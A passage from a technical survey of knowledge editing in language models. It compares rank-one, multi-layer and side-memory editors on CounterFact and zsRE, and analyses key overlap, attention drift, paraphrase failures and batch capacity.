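| AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 99.1 | 94.0 | 68.6 |
| NeuralDB | 2,000 | 99.9 | 86.6 | 88.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 75.8 | 63.1 | 54.0 |
| NeuralDB | 10,000 | 99.2 | 85.9 | 85.6 |

At 2,000 facts, AlphaEdit did better on paraphrases, plausibly because a matrix can return part of a residual when a paraphrase's key has drifted, and part may be enough to change the answer. NeuralDB returns nothing for a key just below its threshold. In GPT-2 XL, however, NeuralDB did better on paraphrases even at 2,000 facts (97.2% against 93.8%). At 10,000 facts in Llama-3-8B, NeuralDB was far ahead on all three CounterFact measures, but its lead in efficacy on zsRE was much smaller (95.9% against 90.5%).

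Fei and colleagues then stored 100,000 zsRE facts for Llama-3-8B. Compared with storing 10,000 facts, efficacy fell from 96.9% to 95.5% and generalisation only from 91.4% to 90.2%. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 56.2 to 56.9. It should not have changed if no exam question matched a stored key, so some questions probably triggered an irrelevant entry, though without visible harm. Specificity did not fall either, but zsRE's specificity questions barely detect lost facts. *WikiBigEdit* is a more realistic test at this scale, with more than 500,000 question-and-answer pairs drawn from real changes to Wikidata.

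### Edits that arrive one at a time

Wang and colleagues compared editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, applying zsRE edits strictly one after another. Each cell gives efficacy, generalisation and specificity as percentages.

| Editor | 1 edit | 1,000 edits | 15,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one edit | 99 / 96 / 96 | 3 / 3 / 2 | not tested |
| AlphaEdit | 98 / 89 / 100 | 84 / 77 / 56 | 2 / 2 / 0 |
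| GRACE | 100 / 46 / 100 | 100 / 37 / 100 | 99 / 28 / 100 |
| WISE | 92 / 84 / 100 | 66 / 64 / 100 | 43 / 41 / 100 |
| MEMOIR | 100 / 100 / 100 | 94 / 85 / 100 | 87 / 78 / 98 |

All three side memories preserved unrelated answers, but GRACE and WISE failed in opposite ways. GRACE kept almost every edit but scored 37% on paraphrases, about the same as the unedited model in Fei and colleagues' tests (36.3%), so its weakness is matching paraphrases to stored edits. WISE did nearly as well on paraphrases as on the edit prompts, but both scores fell as edits accumulated, because either the copy loses edits or the router stops sending prompts to it.

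AlphaEdit's performance depends heavily on the set-up. Wang and colleagues found that it had collapsed by 7,000 edits, while Fei and colleagues found over 90% efficacy after 10,000 edits on the same dataset and model. The results probably differ mainly because Wang and colleagues never grouped edits into batches. Part of a side memory's advantage over editing the weights is therefore that it better handles edits that arrive one at a time.

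GRACE scored low on paraphrases in Wang and colleagues' test, although Hartvigsen and colleagues had found that its edits generalised. A difference in the tests may explain this. Hartvigsen and colleagues gave the editor several wordings of each question as separate edits before testing it on unseen ones, whereas Wang and colleagues gave it one wording per fact. Wang and colleagues tried initial radii of 1, 3 and 10 for GRACE and reported the best result, so too small a radius is unlikely to be the only reason for the low score.

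### When side memories do badly

*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, October 2026), which introduces its own in-weight editor, reported much worse results for the side memories GRACE and WISE on about 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GRACE had an efficacy of 21.8% and WISE 43.6%, compared with 99.8% for AlphaEdit. On Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRACE and WISE both scored about 39%.

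GRACE's efficacy is hard to reconcile with how the method works. Repeating an edit prompt should reproduce the stored key exactly, at distance zero, however many edits came later. The most likely explanation is that the inputs differed between editing and testing. For example, Yang and colleagues score the probability of a whole answer following the prompt. An implementation of GRACE that changes the last token it receives would then act on the end of the answer instead of the end of the prompt. Yang and colleagues also wrap prompts in chat formatting, and a key stored without that formatting would not match.

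These explanations are guesses, because FisherEdit's experimental appendix gives no settings for GRACE or WISE and its results tables have no row for unedited models. GRACE, WISE and MEND work in very different ways, yet on Olmo all three had 39% efficacy, 42–43% generalisation and 62–64% specificity. Their scores would be unlikely to match so closely unless the edits had little effect on the test and left the scores near those of the unedited model.

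The failure on paraphrases is more firmly established. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) let models write freely and had another model judge the answers. They edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. After sequential zsRE edits, GRACE scored 38% on edit prompts and 3% on paraphrases. The unedited model also scored 3% on paraphrases and had the same specificity as GRACE. We would expect these results if GRACE's entries almost never matched anything but the original wording.

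WISE scored 8% on edit prompts in that experiment after just one edit, compared with 92% in Wang and colleagues' test on Llama-3-8B. No other edits were present to interfere, so free generation and the choice of model must explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues may themselves have understated what WISE can do on Llama-3-8B, because they cut its training from 70 steps per edit to 30 to save time.

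### What the matching errors reveal

A side memory changes the model's answer without changing what the original weights W produce, so it can't show where the model stored the original facts.

Storing facts outside the weights helps separate the possible causes of failure. When NeuralDB fails on a paraphrase, either the prompt's key didn't match or the correct residual didn't produce the answer in the new context. Damage to the original matrix can't be the cause, because NeuralDB never changes it. If an in-weight edit with the same key and residual fails on the same paraphrase, matrix damage probably isn't the cause there either. The most likely cause is then the key, especially since a subject's key shifts with the text that precedes it.

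The published comparisons report average scores, so they do not show whether two editors fail on the same paraphrases. GRACE would be a poor choice for testing this because its key comes from the end of the prompt and, unlike a rank-one editor's key, can change with any word in the prompt.

The comparison between NeuralDB and AlphaEdit at 10,000 facts is more useful because both use the same kind of keys and residuals. NeuralDB's high scores show that the keys were still distinct enough to identify the right edit, so AlphaEdit's decline on CounterFact must come largely from combining the edits in the weights. Summed overlaps between keys would explain the decline, but so would other damage from repeatedly changing the weights, since NeuralDB avoids both. AlphaEdit also edits several layers and NeuralDB only one, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause.

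### The costs of a separate store

An explicit list grows with every edit. For each fact edited into Llama-3-8B, NeuralDB stores a key with 14,336 entries and a residual with 4,096. At that rate, 10,000 facts take about 184 million numbers (Fei and colleagues report 150 million), and 100,000 facts take about 1.8 billion, nearly a quarter of the model's size. *HoReN* (2026) describes a more compact codebook that needs 4.08 million parameters per 1,000 edits. The codebook outgrows WISE's fixed-size memory at about 14,000 to 15,000 edits, when it has roughly as many parameters as one down-projection matrix in Llama-3-8B.

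Searching the store takes less computing time. Fei and colleagues found that evaluation took 1.5% longer with 10,000 facts in the store. GRACE made the small T5 model 32% slower, but the delay did not grow as its codebook expanded to about 4,500 entries.

Routing errors are harder to avoid. A threshold that is too strict misses paraphrases, and one that is too loose changes unrelated answers. *HoReN* lists its fixed threshold and its sensitivity to prompt structure among its limitations. It also treats every edit as independent, so it cannot resolve conflicts between older and newer edits. *TANSAR* reports that, on questions combining several stored facts, a nonlinear lookup gave contradictory answers 24% of the time while outdated facts remained in the store, and never after their removal. GRACE and SERAC allow such exact deletion, but WISE does not, because it merges its edits into shared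 weights.

The most serious objection is that a model may repeat an edited fact without reasoning from it. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, changing a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID does not update its answer about the second-to-last one. Wang and colleagues tested a similar kind of inference. One edit associates the Academy Award for Best Picture with the Wassoulou Empire, a former state in West Africa, and the test then asks for the continent. After 100 such edits to Llama-3-8B, the model drew the right inference in 1% of cases with GRACE, 10% with WISE and 20% with MEMOIR. AlphaEdit, which writes into the original weights, did little better at 22%.

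The form in which an edit is retrieved seems to matter more than whether it is stored outside the weights. Ren and colleagues tested SCR, a simple baseline that retrieves relevant edits as text and puts them in the prompt. On the reasoning model, after sequential edits, SCR scored 90% on both edit prompts and paraphrases. On questions that use an edit indirectly, such as through an alias or a reversed relation, it scored 45%, compared with 8% for AlphaEdit and 4% for GRACE. SCR and GRACE both store edits outside the weights, so external storage does not in itself prevent a model from reasoning with a fact. But GRACE returns a vector trained to produce one answer, while SCR returns a statement that the model can use like any other text in its prompt. SCR makes responses slower because the model has to retrieve the text and process a longer prompt.

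## Which prompts an edit reaches: paraphrases, similar subjects and other relations

The algebra of a rank-one edit determines how much it affects each prompt, whereas a side memory needs an explicit rule for matching prompts to edits. Each prompt receives a share p of the residual, where p is the whitened overlap between the prompt's key and the edited key. The linear-memory account adds the empirical prediction that the model's answers will change where p is near 1 and stay the same where p is near 0.

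### Other facts about the same subject

Suppose an edit changes Pierre Curie's birthplace from Paris to Oslo, using the prompt "Pierre Curie was born in". The key at "Curie" cannot depend on the words that follow, so it is the same in the prompt "Pierre Curie worked as a". The edited layer therefore outputs the new value in full for this prompt too, even though it is about Curie's profession.

The model can still answer "physicist" if the new value changes only Curie's birthplace, because attention in later layers can still extract his profession. But if the new value simply promotes the word "Oslo", the model may give "Oslo" as both his birthplace and his profession. The search for v∗ rewards any vector that makes "Oslo" probable after "was born in", and only the penalty on changed continuations of "Pierre Curie is a" discourages changes to Curie's other properties. That prompt is likely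 to be followed by a profession or a nationality, so the penalty should protect "physicist" better than the name of Curie's wife.

In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured the damage by editing 1,683 facts one at a time with this penalty in place. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the true answer remained more probable than the edit's new object. The last column is for a modified edit that limits changes in attention.

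| Model | Test | No edit | Rank-one edit | Rank-one edit with attention limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | Other relations of the edited subject | 79.7 | 11.9 | 27.8 |
| GPT-J (6B) | Neighbouring subjects | 82.4 | 80.3 | 80.9 |
| GPT-J (6B) | Neighbouring subjects, after a sentence stating the edit | 62.0 | 30.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Other relations of the edited subject | 92.7 | 29.4 | 47.7 |
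| Llama-3-8B | Neighbouring subjects | 87.2 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Neighbouring subjects, after a sentence stating the edit | 64.3 | 52.2 | 58.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | Other relations of the edited subject | 83.8 | 15.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | Neighbouring subjects | 80.6 | 72.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | Neighbouring subjects, after a sentence stating the edit | 58.3 | 8.8 | 35.0 |

For each model, the results of the first two tests differ as the overlap predicts. Edits badly damaged the answers to other questions about the edited subject, where p is close to 1, but barely changed the answers to questions about neighbouring subjects. On questions about other relations, GPT-J gave the new object an average probability of 48.4%, compared with 3.3% for the true answer. For example, after an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model tended to give the tower's colour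 as "New York".

The penalty evidently did not prevent this. Giving it more weight makes the edit more specific but less successful. Wang and colleagues found that limiting attention balanced the two better.

Given these results, a high paraphrase score does not show that an edit is limited to one fact. When the words that differ come after the subject, the edited layer cannot distinguish a paraphrase from a question about a different fact about that subject. An edit that made the model answer "Glasgow" to every question about Gazi University would pass CounterFact's tests on the edit prompt, on paraphrases and on neighbouring subjects. Meng and colleagues had good evidence that their edits were specific to a subject, but much less evidence that they were specific to one fact about it.

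Edited models are also insensitive to negation after the subject. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* reports that after an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Across many edits, the change in likelihood on the negated prompt rose almost linearly with the change on the original prompt. The models also answered "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks.

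### Several edits that share one key

A sharper test is to write two facts about one subject at the same time. MEMIT, the method that edits several layers, solves for a whole batch jointly. If n facts have the same key k but residuals r₁ to rₙ, its formula changes the output for k by

ΔWk = r̄ × nh / (1 + nh), where h = kᵀC⁻¹k

and r̄ is the average residual. With two facts, each therefore gets at most half of its own residual, mixed with half of the other's. With 100 facts, its own share is about a hundredth.

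In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) tested this with two versions of 100 false statements, one with "John Smith" as the subject of every statement and one with a different person in each. The table shows how many edits succeeded when MEMIT wrote all 100 as one batch, and how many did with the researchers' repair.

| Model | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, same subject | Repaired version, same subject |
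|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99% | 31% | 67% |

Success dropped sharply with just two facts about the same person and was below 50% with ten. At 100 facts, MEMIT may have achieved almost nothing. Another editor, PMET, scored 23% to 26% on the same facts while leaving nearly all unrelated answers unchanged, so the unedited models may score about as high.

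Fine-tuning one layer worked less well overall, but its success rate depended little on whether the facts shared a subject. In GPT-J, it succeeded on 52% of the facts about John Smith and 47% of those about different people. The difference is probably small because fine-tuning changes the layer's output at every token, including those after the relation, where the keys for the 100 facts differ.

Dong and colleagues also changed the word order. In "John Smith's father is", the key at "Smith" is the same for every relation. In "The name of the father of John Smith is", the relation comes first and can influence the key. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this wording raised the average distance between the keys of two John Smith facts from 0 to 10.5, compared with about 26 for facts about different people. Editing success also rose. Because only the wording changed, this is unusually direct evidence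 that similar keys cause the conflict, although the experiment measured ordinary distance instead of whitened overlap.

Their repair searches for one value that makes the right answer probable for all of a subject's facts, instead of averaging values found separately. With all 100 facts in the batch, success was between 51% and 71%, lower than the rates above 90% mentioned in the paper's abstract. Even at these rates, one vector returned at one token led Llama-3 to answer dozens of different questions about John Smith correctly, so later layers must be able to select the attribute that a question asks for. This supports Meng and colleagues' view that a value holds several properties of a subject, and it suggests that the failures on other relations come partly from the way an ordinary edit chooses its value.

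Edits made one after another also conflict, because the first fact survives only to the extent that the second edit's value still encodes it. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* found this loss with MEMIT, rank-one editing and PMET, using a benchmark of 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each. In a separate test of MEMIT on GPT-J, making more edits per subject reduced efficacy and generalisation but left neighbouring subjects and general language ability unchanged, so the damage was limited to facts that shared a key. *SetKE* (2025) likewise reports that edits to GPT-2 XL became less successful as more of the edited facts overlapped.

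### Similar subjects

The small losses on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects, between 2 and 8 points in the first table, are consistent with the small overlaps that Hu and colleagues measured between most subjects.

In tests on *WikiFactDiff* (2024), a dataset of real changes to Wikidata, every method that changed the model's weights caused more bleed-over among the most similar facts about other subjects than among random ones. Bleed-over also rose with the popularity of the subject, which key overlap does not obviously explain.

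The usual test for similar subjects leaves the edited subject out of the prompt. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) made the test harder by stating the edit before each prompt about a similar subject. In Wang and colleagues' version, the prompt is "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". An edited model that distinguishes the two subjects should still answer "Paris".

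The linear memory does not predict extra damage at "Museum", where the overlap with the Eiffel Tower's key is still small. But the edited layer has already returned the full new value at "Tower", and attention can carry that value to the end of the prompt. As the table shows, even unedited models do worse on this test, because the opening sentence mentions New York. Editing lowered the score by another 32 points in GPT-J, 12 in Llama-3 and 50 in GPT-NeoX. Without the opening sentence, it lowered the score on the same neighbours by 2, 5 and 8 points.

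If the direct effect of overlap is about the same with and without the opening sentence, it accounts for roughly 7% of the damage in GPT-J, 16% in GPT-NeoX and 41% in Llama-3. The rest must have passed through attention, because that is the only way a transformer moves information between tokens. These shares are rough because the opening sentence reduces the true answer's lead, so the same shift from overlap could overturn more answers. The sentence may also change the Louvre's key slightly.

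### What attention does with the new value

To find out which components were responsible, Wang and colleagues copied internal states from an edited GPT-J into the original model while it answered these harder questions. The full edit lowered the probability of the correct answer by 5.26 points. Copying only the MLP outputs of six neighbouring layers lowered it by up to 4.59 points, and copying only the attention outputs of six middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 3.74. These two reductions add up to more than the total because they come from successive stages of one process, in which the edited MLP layer produces a new value and later attention layers respond to it.

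The edit changed attention heads partly by increasing their attention to the edited subject. The researchers call this change attention drift. Across prompts, the increase at the subject's last token, taken from the most affected head in each layer, correlated with the probability of the wrong answer at 0.55 on the harder neighbour test and 0.53 on the test of other relations.

Restoring the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers of the edited model reduced the probability of the edit's new object by 54% on one of the tests and by 90% on the other. The edited matrix still returned the new value at the subject, but attention carried less of it to the end of the prompt. Much of the bleed-over therefore depended on changed attention as well as on the new value.

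The modified edit in the table applies this in the search for v∗ by adding a penalty whenever a head attends to the subject more strongly than any head in that layer of the original model did. It uses the same key and the same formula for writing to W, so every p is unchanged. Yet in GPT-J it raised the score on other relations from 11.9% to 27.8% and the harder neighbour score from 30.4% to 49.4%, while success on paraphrases fell by about 3 points. How much an edit affects other prompts therefore depends on the choice of value as well as on key overlap.

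Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, fine-tuned the same down-projection in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 CounterFact edits with two objectives. With an existing fine-tuning method, the model kept 1.9% of its original answers on unrelated prompts. It kept 44.8% with an objective that stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 85% and penalises changes to the rest of the model's predictions. Both versions learned more than 99% of the edits, but success on paraphrases was lower with the second objective, at 47.4% compared with 55.8%.

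Even with attention drift, key overlap is needed to explain the failures on other relations. Attention can read too much of the new value only if that value appears at the subject, and it appears there in full because the key is the same. When a question mentions only a neighbour, the edit can affect the answer only through key overlap. The linear memory accounts for where the edit writes its value, but it leaves out the layers that determine how much of that value reaches the answer.

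This division also explains why similar failures occur with other methods. Wang and colleagues report them for editors that train an auxiliary network and for editors that leave the original weights unchanged. Any method that places a strong new vector at the subject can attract attention to it.

### Other names for the same subject

An edit should also apply when a prompt uses another name for the subject, but it can fail if that name's key overlaps too little with the key used in the edit. In an example from Yan and colleagues, an edit changes Slovenia's continent from Europe to Antarctica, but the model often reverts to Europe when the prompt says "Republic of Slovenia". Both names may end in the same token, but the words before it change the key.

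They derive two conditions on the keys. For every key kₛ that represents the edited subject, and every key kₒ that represents anything else,

kₛᵀC⁻¹k∗ ≥ β_min and |kₒᵀC⁻¹k∗| ≤ β_max

The first limit is

β_min = (ε₁ + ε₂) / (‖(w_new − w_old)ᵀW_V‖ × ‖v∗‖)

where ε₁ is the old answer's lead over the new one before the edit, ε₂ is the lead that the new answer should have afterwards, w_new and w_old are the output directions of the two answers, and W_V is the matrix through which attention reads the value. The second limit has the same form, but its numerator is the lead that an unrelated subject's own answer has over the new one.

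The conditions can conflict. Suppose an edit improves the new answer's score relative to the old one by 10p, where p is the prompt's overlap with the edited key, and the old answer initially leads by 3. The new answer then leads by 7 on the edit prompt, where p = 1, and by 1 for another name with p = 0.4. For a name with p = 0.2, the old answer still leads by 1, so the edit fails. Doubling the edit's strength to 20p would make it work for that name, but would also change the answer for any neighbouring subject with the same p and initial lead. A stronger value helps only if the subject's other names overlap with the edited key more than its neighbours do.

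Yan and colleagues say that a successful edit must satisfy both conditions, but their derivation shows only that the first is necessary. Because it uses the largest effect that a value of a given length could have, a name below β_min cannot retrieve the edit under their assumptions. A neighbour above β_max may still be unharmed if the new value happens not to affect its answer. They also assume a single attention layer between the edit and the output, with attention already fixed on the subject, so the conditions do not account for attention drift.

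To measure the overlaps in Llama-2-7B, they had GPT-4o-mini write ten alternative names for each of 100 CounterFact subjects. They also shuffled the tokens in the names and, separately, tested prompts with 512 tokens of unrelated text. On a scale where the original key has a value of 1, the overlap was generally below 0.4 for alternative and shuffled names, and sometimes as low as for random keys. With the unrelated text, it ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

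In a larger test, rank-one edits succeeded on all the original prompts, 89.8% of prompts with unrelated text, 61.0% with alternative names and 13.0% with shuffled names. An overlap below 0.4 was therefore often enough for an edit to succeed. This fits the example above, where the shift in the layer's output is proportional to p but the answer changes only once the shift exceeds the old answer's lead. The failures on shuffled names are less worrying because a shuffled name may not identify anyone.

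Their repair, Robust Edit Pathway, changes the keys. It adds a small trained module just before W:

k̂ = k + gate(k) × proj(k)

The projection moves the keys of alternative names towards the edited key, and the gate leaves a key unchanged unless its score exceeds a threshold. The module is trained on variants of the subject's name but not on the new answer. With the module, success on alternative names rose from 61.0% to 88.0% for names used in training and from 62.6% to 75.5% for names not used in training. The share of related facts left unchanged fell only from 96.1% to 94.6%.

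The repair acts on the keys, so its success shows that unstable keys cause many of the failures. It helps less with unseen names, so someone still has to anticipate what else people will call the subject. The gate also makes the method more like a side memory, with its own rule for when an edit applies.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that as the edited layer gets higher, the keys from the original and rephrased prompts become less similar, and edits work less often on the rephrased prompts. An edit at a higher layer also has fewer attention layers above it to carry it forward, so the changing keys may only partly explain the drop in success.

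### Names in other languages

Translation is an extreme form of rephrasing. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited facts in English and computed the overlap p for the same facts in four other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap for German peaked at about 0.4, near layer 12, while for Hindi and Urdu it was below 0.08 in every layer.

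After CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 97.0% of English tests, 89.6% of German tests, and 54.1% to 58.7% of tests in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. The results for the ordinary rank-one edit are harder to interpret because the edits at the chosen layer were poor to begin with. They succeeded in only 50.8% of English tests, fewer than the 72.6% in German.

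Verma and colleagues argue that the keys are not the main obstacle. If r₁ is the residual for the English edit and r₂ the residual that a separate edit in the other language would use, the English edit misses its target by r₂ − pr₁. They split r₂ into γr₁, the part in the same direction as r₁, and r₂⊥, the part at right angles to it:

‖r₂ − pr₁‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − p)² + ‖r₂⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

No value of p can reduce the last term, which was large in their measurements. This may overstate the problem, because many different values can produce the same answer and the English edit does not have to reproduce r₂. Their intervention is more convincing evidence that matching keys is not always enough. Training the model to give translations more similar representations substantially increased the key overlap but improved the transfer of edits only in some cases.

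### Does overlap predict which facts change?

No published study appears to have regressed the damage to individual facts on their whitened key overlap with the edited fact. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* comes closest, but it instead uses the cosine similarity between two facts' running states at the subject's last token, in the last layer that causal tracing identifies as important.

The paper compares this similarity with the effect of an edit for 1,000 pairs of facts per model. For rank-one edits, the rank correlation between the similarity and the overall change in the model's output was 0.86 in GPT-J, 0.91 in GPT-2 XL and 0.80 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. (A second table gives 0.71 for what seems to be the same Llama-3 measurement.) The correlation with the change in the log-probability of the original answer was between 0.71 and 0.80. Edits had little effect below a cosine similarity of about 0.7,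 and the effects grew quickly above it.

These relationships are strong, but they would probably be weaker for facts chosen at random. The researchers selected the pairs to cover a wide range of damage. The corpus contains many facts about the same people, such as Audrey Hepburn's places of birth, death and burial, so some of the correlation may come from the contrast between same-subject and different-subject pairs. The study also measures the size of a change, which may not be large enough to alter the model's answer.

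High similarity also did not guarantee damage. Editing Denmark's capital to London in GPT-2 XL changed the log-probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital by only 0.07, despite a similarity of 0.88. The paper also describes some larger changes as minimal, including a log-probability change of 2.12, which made the answer about eight times more or less likely.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* found that a gradient-based measure had correlations of up to 0.85 for facts that should change after an edit, but no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same.

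*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) reports that, in a model with an explicit, addressable memory, an edit to a single memory row changed more of the other facts whose hidden states were similar to the edited fact's. Among facts in the same part of the memory, about 5% changed when the cosine similarity was below 0.2, 21% when it was between 0.2 and 0.4, and 50% when it was between 0.4 and 0.6. Unrelated facts chosen at random hardly changed. An ordinary transformer has no separate memory of this kind, so the percentages may not carry over.

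A regression would have to include popularity as an alternative explanation. In fine-tuning experiments by Zhang and colleagues, facts with popular answers were easier to lose, and updates to them changed attention more when the model processed related facts.

A decisive experiment would start each edit from the original weights and sample unedited facts evenly across the range of p, regardless of how much the edit changed them. For each fact, researchers would record p at the edited layer, the original lead of the true answer, the popularity of the subject and the answer, and the fact's similarity in meaning to the edited fact. They would analyse facts about the edited subject separately. If the layer acts as a linear memory, the true answer's lead should shrink in proportion to p, after allowing for how much the residual favours the new answer in that prompt.

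The same experiment could test whether overlap or attention caused each failure by running the damaged prompt three more times. Researchers would restore the original output of W at the tested subject's last token in the first run, the original attention weights in the later layers in the second, and both in the third. If the first run recovers the true answer, overlap caused the failure. If the second does but the first does not, the later layers were taking in too much of an edited value from elsewhere in the prompt.

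## How many facts can be written in one batch

If a layer works as a linear memory, an editor should be able to write many facts into it with one calculation. The rank-one formula adds only one association, which it satisfies exactly. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduces MEMIT, which instead fits all the facts, old and new, together and allows some error in each. Most later batch editors are based on MEMIT.

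### Solving for many facts at once

Let K₀ and V₀ hold the old keys and values, and K₁ and V₁ the new ones. MEMIT looks for the matrix that makes the total squared error on both sets as small as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Ŵ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ

By assumption, the trained W already solves the problem for the old pairs alone, so WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ. Subtracting this removes V₀, as in the rank-one derivation, and leaves

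Ŵ = W + RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

The columns of R are the residuals of the new facts. The real K₀ is unknown, so the editor replaces K₀K₀ᵀ with λ times the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text. A sum over n keys is n times their average, so λ is in effect an assumed number of old associations. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses 15,000, a typical value, for GPT-J but 4,000 for a Llama model. Researchers choose a λ that works well without counting the associations the layer stores.

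Because of this compromise, the layer does not write new facts in full. For a single new key k, it adds a fraction h/(1 + h) of the residual, where h = kᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹k. The average of h over ordinary text is the number of entries in a key divided by λ. In GPT-J, this is 16,384/15,000, or about 1.1. A new key with this average h would receive about half of its residual in one layer. Keys along rarely used directions would receive more.

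### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT reduces this shortfall by editing several layers. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, which causal tracing on 501 facts had identified as the layers whose MLPs matter most at the last subject token.

The editor first uses gradient descent to find a running state z after layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. It then works upwards from layer 3. At each layer it computes the current keys, measures how far the state after layer 8 still is from z, and divides that distance by the number of layers left to edit. The target for layer 3 is therefore a sixth of the change, for layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and for layer 8 everything still missing. If the state has to move by 12 units, for example, the target for layer 3 is 2. If the edit there moves the state by only 1, 11 units remain, and the target for layer 4 is 11/5 = 2.2. The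 editor has to recompute the keys after each step because changing one layer alters the inputs to the layers above it.

This design no longer requires a fact to be written in one layer, which fits Meng and colleagues' hypothesis that successive layers add properties to the subject. But it doesn't show that the original facts were spread across layers, since six small writes can outweigh an old fact wherever it came from.

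The exact coordination between layers may not matter much either. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports writing 10,000 CounterFact edits into five layers of Qwen3-8B. Efficacy was 92.1% when changes in lower layers affected the targets for higher ones, and 91.3% when the editor solved each layer independently. On zsRE the figures were 91.3% and 90.9%.

### Results up to 10,000 facts

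The original 2022 tests wrote up to 10,000 facts into GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The table gives the results at 10,000 facts and includes fine-tuning with weight decay for comparison.

| Model and dataset | Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, zsRE | None | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |
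| GPT-J, CounterFact | None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, CounterFact | None | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-NeoX, CounterFact | MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

MEMIT lowered specificity on CounterFact by about ten points, far more than a single rank-one edit does. The edited model's text stayed about as varied as the unedited GPT-J's, scoring 619.9 compared with 622.4 on a measure that falls when a model repeats itself. The fine-tuned model could rank the right answer first, but its score fell to 293.9 and it could no longer write normally.

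Mixing different kinds of fact in a batch made little difference. With up to 700 facts from two relations, the score was close to the average of the two relations edited separately. A linear memory predicts this as long as the subjects have different keys. (Several facts about one subject share a key, and they do conflict.)

Liu and colleagues provide more recent results on how performance changes with the number of edits. Their method processes edits one at a time but produces the same matrix as solving for all of them jointly, and its scores matched those of batch editing at 2,000 and 10,000 edits. The table shows its results on Qwen3-8B, where an edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's top prediction. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.

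| Dataset | Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact | 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact | 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |
| zsRE | 1,000 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 | 73.5 |
| zsRE | 5,000 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 37.8 | 74.5 |
| zsRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 | 70.5 |

Every score declines slowly. Much of the low specificity on CounterFact comes from the strict scoring. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two side-memory methods that leave the original weights unchanged scored 21.6% on the same measure. A batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8% there after 10,000 edits, with 92.5% efficacy and 71.4% generalisation, so it preserved nearly all the specificity the test could measure. There is no such baseline for Qwen3, so the table can't show how much the first 1,000 edits reduced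 specificity.

Batch edits also work in models that don't generate text from left to right. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) wrote 500 facts in one batch into LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked positions over several passes. Across generation settings, efficacy was 82% to 86% in LLaDA and 93% to 95% in Dream. Edits succeeded at a broad range of layers, and the best range only partly overlapped with the range identified by causal tracing.

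Edits to these models succeeded much less often when the new answer was several tokens long. The search for the value used only fully masked answers, but the model also has to complete partly filled ones. Adding those to the search restored much of the lost performance, so the failures came mainly from the choice of value rather than a lack of capacity in the matrix.

### How full is the matrix?

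A linear layer can exactly recall at most one arbitrary value per entry in the key, which is 14,336 values for a down-projection in Llama-3-8B. Batches of 10,000 facts are already close to this limit, and MEMIT has to store particular values while also preserving old ones, so some decline in efficacy at that scale is unsurprising.

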